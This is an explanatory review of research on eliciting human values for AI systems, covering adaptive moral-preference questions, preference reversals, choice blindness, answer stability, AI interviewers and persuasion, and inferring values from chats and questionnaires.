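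A fixed list of features causes a related problem. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. Each patient's profile might list years on the waiting list, elderly dependants, weekly working hours and expected years of life gained. Tools usually assume a person gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. But someone might count dependants only when the patient is young, or care whether the patient is over 50 but not about their exact age. Someone else might decide by a feature that isn't listed, such as whether the patient's past behaviour caused the illness.

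Keswani and colleagues simulated people who departed from the assumed model in these ways, and compared adaptive questions with random ones over up to 50 comparisons. One adaptive method was Bayesian and chose questions by information gain. The other was simpler and chose the pair of patients it predicted the person would find closest to a tie.

When the simulated people used fixed weights, both adaptive methods learned faster than random questions. This advantage mostly disappeared when people followed if-then rules. With many features, the Bayesian method was then only marginally better than random questions, and with few features, both adaptive methods were similar to random questions or worse. Leaving out features that people relied on made every method less accurate and narrowed the gap between them. The adaptive tool chooses questions to pin down the weights, but no set of weights describes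 these people. Random questions waste more of the person's time, but some of them test points that the tool would skip as already settled.

Adaptive methods can also select the questions that people answer least consistently. In a study of kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues describe, participants saw some pairs of patients repeatedly. On certain pairs, 10% to 18% of their choices differed from their usual choice, and they seemed to be less consistent on pairs they found difficult. A method that looks for near-ties will pick many such pairs. In the simulations, that method lost its advantage as answers to close comparisons became noisier, while the Bayesian method kept it. Neither helped much when the weights varied from one question to the next, and adaptive methods could do worse than random ones when people changed their preferences partway through.

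Keswani and colleagues found that adaptive questions still helped when people departed only slightly from the assumed model, so these results don't show that random questions are generally better. They also suggest remedies, such as letting the model include interactions between features from the start, but most of these require the developer to know in advance how people will depart from the model. Because the participants were simulated, the results show what would happen if people reasoned in these ways, but not how many people do.

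A developer can check for a bad fit before using the profile. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a tool that asked real users about 40 adaptive questions on average, then ten more at random. The researchers compared each user's answers to the random questions with the answers the learned weights predicted. If the predictions are poor, either the user answers inconsistently or weights are the wrong way to describe the user's values. The ten questions can't show which feature is missing, because they come from the same list. To find that out, the tool would have to ask an open question, such as what else the user would want to know about the two patients.

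## Whether answers about values are stable and sincere

Adaptive tools, like most questionnaires, treat an answer as a report of a view the person has already settled on. Suppose Joan tells an interviewer that she reads the news at midnight because citizens ought to be informed. She might have given a different reason on another day, and she might have said this one to sound respectable or made it up on the spot. The question may also have made her think, so that she now holds a view she didn't hold before.

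The transcript would look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes further evidence.

| Why the answer may mislead | What a researcher could do | What to expect if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ask again on other days | Answers scatter around a usual one, and averaging them helps |
| The wish to look good | Change who is listening | Answers become less flattering in private |
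| A reason invented afterwards | Secretly swap the choice she is explaining | She explains the substitute just as well |
| A view formed while answering | Vary the questions, then return weeks later | The view depends on the questions she got, but may last |

Several causes can be at work in one answer.

### Consistent answers that contradict each other

Noise is the most convenient explanation for inconsistent answers, because asking more questions reduces it. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed that noise can't be the whole explanation. In the study, 173 students considered pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, a safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. The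 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

If students' choices and prices reflected one underlying preference, they would put a higher price on the bet they picked. But after picking the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. After picking the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

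Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness alone would produce. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability of a slip when choosing, and s the probability of a slip when pricing. The two mismatches then have these probabilities:

picks the safe bet, prices the long shot higher = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

picks the long shot, prices the safe bet higher = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

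The students' answers would fit this model only if p(1 − p) were 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25. The closest fit is at p = 0.5, where the model predicts that the two mismatches are equally common, whereas they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all the answers.

The more likely explanation is that people focus on different things when answering the two questions. When pricing a bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, whereas when choosing between bets, they can compare the odds directly. In a second experiment, raising the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's led more people to price the long shot higher, but had almost no effect on which bet they picked. Even among 14 students who received careful coaching and played for cash, 11 reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later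 found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript in which a student chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times he saw the pair. Yet he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His answers were reliable by the usual retest standard, because he ranked the bets the same way whenever he faced the same kind of question, but his choices and his prices ranked them in opposite orders. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred to play, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and with neither bet.

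The usual ways of asking about values differ in a similar way to the ways of asking about bets. A questionnaire has Joan rate each value separately, much like naming a price for each bet, while an adaptive tool often makes her choose between two values. She could consistently rate being informed above sleep and still choose sleep whenever she has to give one up. Neither retesting nor the PVQ's internal consistency would reveal this, so a developer would have to ask in both ways to find it.

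### Reasons that follow the answer

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a magic trick to test whether the reasons people give for an answer come before the answer. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, while others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

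The survey was on a clipboard, and some statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed new statements underneath. The experimenter then asked participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", but the participants' ratings were unchanged.

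People corrected slightly under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. About 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had marked. Indifference doesn't explain this well, because the accepted reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

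These people may still have had opinions on surveillance. Someone who sees her own mark next to a statement has good reason to think she agreed with it, and the experimenter encouraged this by summing up each answer in a question, such as "so you do agree that…?" She may have been explaining what she took to be a record of her view without checking whether she still held it.

The experiment casts more doubt on people's reasons than on their ratings. Three raters read the explanations without seeing the ratings and tried to guess them. Their guesses correlated at 0.59 with the real ratings when nobody had tampered with the answer, and at 0.71 with the reversed ratings when people had accepted a reversed rating as their own. People's reasons for ratings they had never given therefore fitted those ratings at least as well as their reasons for real ratings fitted the real ones. An interviewer,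 human or AI, can't tell from a fluent and fitting reason whether it guided the person's choice.

Invented reasons can also have lasting effects. The failure to notice that a chosen option has been swapped is called choice blindness, and researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*). In some studies, people liked the substituted option more within seconds of accepting it. If that preference lasts, the invented reason has helped to give them a real reason for choosing that option.

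### The same question on ten days

Repeating a question shows how much of an answer is noise, but few researchers who teach people's moral views to AI systems do this. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports the kidney study whose inconsistent answers were mentioned in the discussion of adaptive questions. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs were repeated, with the patients and their features reordered to make them less recognisable. The analysis of the larger of two experiments included 52 people.

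When people chose between two patients and one was better on nearly every count, they gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. In one of the closer cases, patient A had waited longer, would gain ten years of life and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain twenty years and had no such dependant. The two also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. The group split almost evenly between them, and individuals departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time.

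On that pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason. Answers were least stable when a person's other choices implied that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some of these people may have been indifferent, and so could choose A one day and B the next while holding a stable view, though the patients would not be indifferent.

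People also changed how they weighed the features. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed 79.6% of the time, only slightly more often than models of different people, which agreed 73.4% of the time. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly, so even models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

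*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) later found similar instability in a larger sample. The 404 people analysed completed three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. One group of 147 people gave steady answers and relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. Another group of 153 kept changing both their answers and the weight they gave to each feature. A model trained on a person's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often in the second group, so instability limits how well any profile can predict someone.

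It is hard to say which of these changes a developer should respect. People who simplify their reasoning may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired of answering questions about kidneys. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow people in the first case and ignore the change in the second, but that no one can tell from choices alone which has happened. Finding out requires asking people why they changed, and they may invent reasons.

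### Telling a machine and telling a person

Repeating a question doesn't correct for the wish to look good, because someone who gives a flattering answer once will probably give it again. The usual remedy is privacy. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for sensitive topics, such as money and sexuality, on which people may adjust their answers for a human. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing finances, crime and violence with an AI interviewer as with a person. But people who feel comfortable may still not be candid, and the study relied on self-reported comfort.

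Guven and colleagues randomly assigned students to a human or an AI interviewer, but their experiment can't settle the matter either. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had, and the interviewers also differed in their speed and their questions. Any difference in what students disclosed could have come from that knowledge or from how the interviews were conducted.

A better design would keep the interviewer the same and change only what people believe about it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes persuasion experiments of this kind. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their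 minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

The same deception could test candour. If people give less flattering reasons when they think they are talking to a machine than when they think they are talking to a person, their belief about who is listening has changed their answers. Researchers would still need other evidence to tell which answers were true, since people may also take a machine less seriously. People who don't argue with an AI may also leave its mistakes uncorrected, so privacy could make their answers more candid but also make them more likely to accept the interviewer's version of what they said.

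### What the interviewer adds

An interviewer can influence an answer without meaning to. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) gives examples of a chatbot's follow-up questions in a survey. One respondent, asked about economic conditions, wrote that the local food bank needed more donations because more people were in need. The chatbot accurately restated the point about need, then asked how the economy was affecting people's ability to provide for themselves. This question returned to the survey's topic, but it also assumed that the economy was to blame. "Why do you think more people need help?" would have let the respondent name a cause.

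Agreeable paraphrases carry a different risk, because a person who has seen one accurate summary may stop checking later ones. A summary can also supply words that the person then adopts, as may have happened with "loyalty" and "blessing" on the Religious Adherence card.

Persuasion research gives some idea of how far a conversation can move a stated view. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people's opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the person's view moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments when the subject came up moved it by about 1 point. The subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people assigned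 to that chatbot never saw it mentioned.

An interview isn't designed to persuade, so the 21-point change doesn't estimate its effect. Velez and colleagues also measured the change right after the conversation, and chose the topic partly because few Americans have settled views on it. But people also lack settled views on many questions about values, and an interview resembles the open conversation in one important way, since both keep the person on the subject.

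Another part of the study comes closer to a biased interview. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to give either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open argument about basic income, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot that only asks questions would probably have less influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, attribute AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to how much information it can supply quickly, and an interviewer doesn't need to supply any.

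Conversation can also change how sure people are. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that talking with an AI about political issues lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. There was no sign that confidence rose, although some of the chatbots were told to strengthen people's views. A profile that records only Joan's position would miss such a change, so an interviewer should ask how sure she is before and after the conversation.

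### Whether there was a value to find

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many answers don't report a value, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion by building a judgement from whatever the question brings to mind. According to the paper, developers who train AI systems on such answers assume they are measuring something stable, when they should first ask "whether the preference existed at all before someone went looking for it". On this view, interviewing such people for longer produces more elaborate answers but doesn't uncover a value.

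The opposing view is that people often learn what they value by answering questions, and that what they arrive at is still their own, even if it is new. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Four changed their opinions while giving reasons. One of them first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then realised they might indicate the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six people were unsure of some of their decisions, and several said they would need to know more. Keswani and colleagues think such discussions could be desirable if they bring people closer to their final preferences. Nobody asked the four again later, so the study can't establish whether this happened.

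Hall and colleagues also argue against concluding that people who accept a reversal have no real attitude. By that standard, about half of Swedes would have none on the most prominent moral issues in their country's news. They suggest that some of this flexibility may be healthy, since a person can reasonably see both sides of a hard question.

The experiments seem to support a position between the two. People in the kidney studies almost never wavered about clear cases, so they already had some idea of what counts in a patient's favour. Students in the betting experiments presumably all wanted better odds and more money. But how much of one thing people would give up for another changed with the day or the method. Many of Hall's statements also involved a trade-off, such as privacy against safety, and someone who cares about both can sincerely argue either side. If this is right, Joan's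 concern for sleep and for being informed may both be real and lasting, even though she works out the exact balance between them when asked. The sceptics' doubts would then apply to precise weights but not to values in general.

A sceptic who claims that a respondent has no settled view has to rule out ordinary noise by asking on several days and shuffling the layout. She should also reverse the wording and ask for both ratings and choices. If the answers still depend on the method, the profile should record that the respondent has no settled view, though few tools allow this. Many studies ask only once. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compared people's stated priorities with the AI responses they rewarded, measured the priorities once and acknowledges that their stability is untested.

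Someone who believes that questioning helps people discover their values has to show that the questions were fair. Researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers who raise the same considerations in a different order or from opposite starting points. If people end up with similar views with different interviewers, the interviewer's influence is probably small. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) includes a simpler control, in which one group of participants all answered the same four follow-up questions, as well as questions an AI had tailored to each of them. They answered the four shared questions after deciding on a set of dilemmas, so those questions couldn't influence their decisions.

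People also need a chance to revise their answers, and some time away from the interviewer. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences for real money, their questioning became more and more directive. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after seeing how someone could exploit their inconsistency, while two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed an answer may have noticed a mistake or given in to a persistent experimenter. Asking them again a week later, without pressure, could have shown which.

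How stable answers appear also depends on how the researcher asks again. *PRISM-X* (2026) returned to 530 people about 22 months after they had described how an AI system should behave, and 92% agreed that their earlier answer still represented their preferences. That suggests considerable stability, but participants saw their old text first and could leave it as it was. The people in the park also saw what looked like their own earlier answers, and they often defended the opposite of what they had marked. A stricter test would have people write a new answer before they see the old one, then compare the two and decide which they stand by.

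## Inferring values from messages and chats

People write messages without an interviewer present, so nobody presses them for reasons or paraphrases their answers. Joan's messages to her sister also record what she said at the time, which she might not remember correctly in an interview. But she wrote them to arrange lunches and complain about work, so someone still has to infer her values from them. Researchers now mostly use language models for this.

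### From word lists to language models

The first automatic methods counted how often someone used words from a list that a researcher had drawn up for each value. *Whose Values?* describes one such dictionary for Schwartz's values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues published the dictionary in 2020 and based it on Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. Counting words takes little computation and is easy to check, but it ignores what a sentence means. If "tradition" is on the list, "I can't face another family tradition" raises Joan's score for tradition, while a long message about cooking her grandmother's recipes for a religious holiday might not.

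Researchers then trained models on texts that people had labelled with values. In 2023, Van der Meer and colleagues applied one of these models to 11.4 million Reddit comments by 19,000 users and found that differences in users' values were related to how much they disagreed. A year later, Borenstein and colleagues trained models to detect whether a post was for or against a value, which a simple word count can't do.

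A current language model can infer values from messages without labelled examples. A developer gives it a conversation and definitions of the values, and it returns a rating and a reason for each value. It can take the other person's messages into account, so it has some chance of recognising that "sure, whatever you think" is agreement in one chat and irritation in another.

### Rating one conversation at a time

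*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that gives a person a separate value profile for each of their relationships. The person uploads chat logs from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and iMessage, each covering one other person or group. The software splits a log into separate conversations wherever more than two hours pass between messages. In pilot tests, thresholds under an hour often broke up a single discussion, and thresholds over four hours merged unrelated ones. However, on three of an author's chat logs, every threshold from half an hour to twelve hours produced nearly the same profile.

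A language model then reads each conversation and rates how strongly the person demonstrates each of Schwartz's ten original values. A 5 means the person clearly demonstrates the value, and a 1 means they reject it or act against it. If the conversation contains no evidence about that value, the model enters −1, for "no data", and the software leaves that rating out of the profile.

The model often failed to distinguish opposition to a value from a lack of evidence. To keep the chats private, Koo and colleagues used Gemma 3-27B-IT, which is small enough to run on a single graphics chip under their control. In early tests, 38% of its ratings were 1s, compared with 3.4% for the larger GPT-5.2. In about 70% of the cases where Gemma gave a 1, GPT-5.2 had found no data. Koo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that a topic's absence is not evidence against a value, which reduced the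 share of 1s to 20%. Some of the remaining gap came from different standards of evidence. For example, Gemma might treat putting off work as a rejection of conformity, while GPT-5.2 would treat one such remark as insufficient evidence.

Gemma therefore also gives two scores from 0 to 100. Insight is how much the whole conversation reveals about the person's values, and confidence is how strong the evidence is for one particular value. Together they determine how much a rating counts:

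weight = [(1 − α) + α · insight/100] · confidence/100

Koo and colleagues set α to 0.8, so a conversation with an insight score of 100 counts five times as much as one with a score of 0. The profile's score for a value is the weighted average of its ratings:

score = Σ(weight · rating) / Σ(weight)

Suppose Joan's log with her sister contains two conversations with evidence about benevolence.

| Conversation | Rating | Insight | Confidence | Weight |
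|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan spends an hour helping her sister choose a care home for their father | 5 | 90 | 80 | 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736 |
| Joan refuses to lend her sister the car | 2 | 10 | 50 | 0.28 × 0.50 = 0.140 |

The weighted average is (0.736 × 5 + 0.140 × 2) / 0.876, or about 4.5, compared with a plain average of 3.5. The weighting keeps a curt message about a car from cancelling out an hour of help. However, the same model produces both the weights and the ratings, so if it misreads a joke with high confidence, the weighting does not reduce the effect of the mistake.

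### Testing the profiles on 18 people

Koo and colleagues tried the system on 18 people, with a median age of 19.5, who uploaded 79 chat logs. They first tested whether the profiles differed between relationships. The software built a profile for each relationship from 70% of its conversations, then matched held-out conversations to the most similar profile. It chose the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and beat chance for 16 of the 18 people.

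Topics could account for much of the difference between the profiles. One participant, who scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, attributed this to "the specifics of what we were talking about". A program that sorted conversations by topic and ignored values might have matched them just as well, but the study didn't test one.

The second test was whether people saw the same differences themselves. Each participant rated their agreement with up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my friends". They did this before seeing any results, so the system's explanations could not have persuaded them. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the system on which relationship brought out more of the value 71.2% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

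But the system asked each person only about the largest differences it had detected, and only if they were statistically significant. Koo and colleagues reason that people can't judge subtle differences well, so a disagreement about one wouldn't show whether the person or the system was wrong. That is sensible, but it means the 71.2% applies only to the system's clearest findings. A user viewing her whole profile would also see many smaller differences that nobody has checked.

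Some of the agreement could also come from common knowledge about relationships. Most people would guess, without reading the messages, that a student shows more achievement toward an adviser than toward friends. Researchers could measure this by telling strangers only who each chat was with and asking them to guess the direction of the difference. If the strangers were right 70% of the time, the messages would have added very little.

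Koo and colleagues report, as further evidence, that the ratings follow Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values correlated at 0.26 on average and opposite values at −0.17. This is weaker support than it seems, because they instructed the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, and it may have learned from the theory which values should go together.

When participants opened the conversations behind their profiles, they found mistakes. One had a low score for universalism with his mother because the model took a joke literally. Another had exchanged seemingly threatening religious messages that were an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. A third had worked hard to finish a group task. The model attributed this to concern for the group's welfare, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". The third mistake is the hardest to fix, because either motive could produce the same messages.

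### Different values for different audiences

Koo and colleagues call these profiles demonstrated values, meaning the values someone expresses in a particular relationship, rather than estimates of what that person values in general. One participant, who had uploaded chats from two group projects, scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led than in the other. He thought each profile reflected what that project had required of him.

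A profile that pooled all of someone's chats would mostly describe the relationships they text about most. One participant texted his peers but phoned his father about anything important, so their chat log contained little of substance. Another said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. People can also leave out whole relationships, and some pilot participants admitted withholding conversations they found too sensitive.

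One participant suggested a way to derive a general profile from these separate ones. She thought the values that stayed the same across her relationships described her, while those that varied described how she treated different people. This fits the idea that a value matters across many situations. Researchers could easily test this by checking whether the stable scores match people's questionnaire answers better than the variable ones do. Even if they do, a value could still not show in any chat, or a habit of speech could look like a value in all of them.

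The developer of an AI assistant usually has even less to go on, because it sees only what a person says to the assistant.

### A month of chatting with a bot

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how much a model could infer from such chats. Twenty people in their twenties talked to a chatbot called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. Day's basic instructions were to talk like a good friend, with no mention of values. But before each session, a second model reviewed the earlier chats and wrote a strategy for Day, and one version of the second model's instructions asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The conversations were therefore somewhere between ordinary messages and an interview.

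A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's messages and filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire as if it were that person. Participants had also completed the questionnaire themselves. The model's answers matched theirs exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point 63.6% of the time.

Being within one point on a six-point scale is not very demanding. Two random answers would be that close 44% of the time. A model could do better by always answering 5, which is within one point of 4, 5 and 6. A fairer comparison would be with a guess based on the average person's answers, but Yun and colleagues don't report that comparison.

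They also showed each person two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own survey answers and one from the model's, and asked which represented them better. Fifteen of the twenty chose their own. But survey answers can be wrong too. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one realised she had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale.

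### What the correlation measures

Yun and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the model's answers and the participants'. They describe it as an aggregate "at the value level", so it probably doesn't measure how well the model's answers matched each person's. This most likely means they averaged each of the nineteen values over the whole group, once using the surveys and once using the model's answers, and then correlated the two lists of averages. They don't spell out the calculation, so they may have pooled everyone's individual scores instead.

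On either reading, a model could get a high correlation without telling people apart. If nearly all twenty people care a lot about their friends and very little about being rich, a model that gave everyone the same profile, with friends near the top and wealth near the bottom, would do well. The paper gives no correlation for individual participants.

It does report a weighted kappa for each value, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance. It averages about 0.25 over the nineteen values. For independent thought, the model was within one point 74.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.01, so the model's answers gave almost no indication of who cared about independent thought more than others. Humility had the highest kappa, at 0.48, although fewer answers were within one point (58.7%).

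### When silence looks like indifference

One questionnaire item asks whether it is important to the person that his country is secure and stable. A participant had answered 5 ("like me"). The model gave him a 2, with a first-person explanation that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats with Day. When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

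Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own. He might also have had a real insight, since people can tick "like me" next to a respectable statement without having thought much about it. But the model's answer wasn't based on any evidence, so if he was right to change his mind, the model was correct only by luck.

The questionnaire made this kind of error likely, because the model had to choose a number from 1 to 6 for every item. Koo and colleagues' "no data" code would have let it leave items blank. Their results suggest it would often need to, since Gemma found evidence about tradition in only 18% of conversations and about universalism in 21%. People rarely discuss their country's stability with friends, however much they care about it, but they do discuss food. The model answering the questionnaire took one participant's cheap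 kebab as evidence that he didn't care about wealth, although he had rated wealth 5 and found the reasoning "super forced".

The model's guess can still be right when a participant has never discussed the topic. Another participant had never discussed national security either, but the model gave him a 5, matching his own answer. It based this on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. The precision of the guess impressed him. But the model's explanations are just as fluent when its guesses are wrong. It reported 95% confidence that one woman strongly wanted to avoid being shamed, because she had described herself as "embarrassed to exist". It gave her a 6, but she had given herself a 3 and said she didn't much care what others thought of her.

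The explanations changed how several people saw themselves. A historian had given herself a 5 for caring about nature, and the model gave her a 2. She decided the difference was fair because she cared about nature but did little about it. She may have learned something, but she had also switched from judging what she valued to judging what she did, and the questionnaire is about values. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. This suggests that the explanations were convincing, but it is much weaker evidence that they were accurate.

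The experiment with reversed survey answers showed that people can defend views they never expressed, so a person's agreement with a score after reading an explanation is weak evidence that the score is right. Researchers could measure this effect by giving some participants a fluent explanation for a deliberately wrong score, then telling those who accepted it that the score was wrong. Yun and colleagues propose that future systems ask for the person's own view first, and show reasons why an inference might be wrong alongside the messages it relies on.

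### Readers who see different values

Even when a message contains evidence of values, readers may disagree about which ones. For *Whose Values?*, 1,079 Americans completed some training and passed a short test, then rated how strongly posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Together they rated 5,211 posts. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it expressed concern for all people and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some thought the post was a reminder not to presume to know other people's lives, while others saw little humility in it.

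The researchers ranked the nineteen values by how strongly each reader saw them in a post, then compared the rankings.

| A reader's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given only short definitions | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on posts that readers agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

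These figures understate the agreement, because most posts express few values and most ratings are therefore 0. If one reader marks only humility and another marks only tolerance, they agree on seventeen of the nineteen values, but their correlation is about −0.05. If neither marks anything, they agree completely, but the calculation has to leave that post out. The comparison between rows is more informative than the absolute numbers, and it suggests that a language model working from definitions alone agrees with a typical reader a little less than another person would.

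Some of the disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The best model adjusted its predictions to each reader, using their answers to 25 calibration questions about particular posts.

That would help a news feed show Joan posts that she would see as tolerant. It wouldn't help infer her values from her own posts, because the raters hadn't written the posts they judged, and nobody asked the writers what they had meant. A model could correctly predict which values every reader would see in Joan's posts and still be wrong about the values she holds.

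Averaging over many conversations removes some noise. When Koo and colleagues had twelve language models rate the same four chat logs, the average profiles correlated at 0.81, although the models often differed by about a point on a single conversation. But averaging can't remove a misreading that all the models share, such as treating blunt teasing between close friends as a lack of benevolence. Koo and colleagues didn't have people label the participants' chats, partly to protect privacy and partly because strangers wouldn't know the history behind the chats.

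### A parallel test with inner states

A larger study of a related problem helps to show which inferences from messages are likely to work. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny et al., 2026) used Instagram messages donated by 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Ten language models read each person's messages from one month and predicted their answers to questionnaires about that month. The questionnaires covered mental health and social life rather than values. Some asked about events and others about feelings, so the researchers could compare the two.

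In the table, closeness is how near the predicted scores were to the real ones, with 100% meaning identical. The correlation measures whether people with higher real scores also got higher predicted scores.

| Questionnaire | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 82.0% | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers, such as exclusion | 91.6% | 0.27 |
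| Belonging | 76.1% | 0.05 |
| Sleep disturbed by social media | 73.9% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | −0.14 |
| Social support | 69.4% | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | −0.23 |

The models did better on the first three questionnaires, which mostly ask about things that can happen in a message. They did badly when the answer depended on how the person experienced events. Scores for comparing oneself with others were closer to the truth than scores for talking about mental health, but they didn't help identify which people compared themselves more. Yun and colleagues' results for independent thought followed the same pattern.

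The models' written reasoning helps explain the failures. One model found friends listening to a participant and offering practical help, and predicted a support score of 3.8, but the actual score was 0. Another took affectionate messages as proof of belonging and predicted the maximum of 7 for someone who had scored 2. Models also repeated the mistake about national security. One found no message linking social media to anxiety or withdrawal, so it predicted 0 for problematic internet use, but the actual score was 3.33.

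Stronger models might do better, since the researchers tested only models they could run on their own secure computers. But Ding and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is missing information, because no model can recover a feeling that the messages don't express. One of their comparisons supports this. When they changed the models' search to look for everyday ways of expressing each experience, instead of the questionnaire's formal wording, predictions about peer experiences improved, but predicted support scores moved further from the truth. Still, feelings can leave indirect traces, and a better model might detect some that these models missed.

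Values seem harder to infer from messages than an event such as being excluded from a group chat. What matters to a person depends partly on how they see their choices, and, as with feeling supported, they may never put that into a message. When they do, as in "I'd rather be poor than work for them", a model has direct evidence of their values, provided they aren't joking.

Ding and colleagues suggest that a system should separate what it observed from what it inferred, and state what it can't tell from the messages. Joan's profile might then record that she argued with her sister about the election on four evenings, and that she may value being informed. It would add that the chats don't show whether she follows the news out of duty or because she enjoys the arguments. The system could then ask her, although Ding and colleagues have yet to test whether this works.

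## Inferring values from browsing, viewing and device records

Most of the data Joan's devices record doesn't include her own words. Her phone logs which apps she opens and for how long, her browser keeps a list of the sites she visits, and a video service stores what she watches. These records cover more of her day than her messages do, and producing them takes her no effort. But a record of a visit to a news site doesn't show why she went there, so researchers who want to connect the visit to a value need another source of information, for which they have usually used questionnaires.

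### Training a predictor on questionnaire scores

In the standard design, researchers collect device records and questionnaire answers from the same people. They use a program to find patterns in the records that go with high or low questionnaire scores. They then use these patterns to predict the scores of people whose answers were withheld from the program, and compare the predictions with the actual scores.

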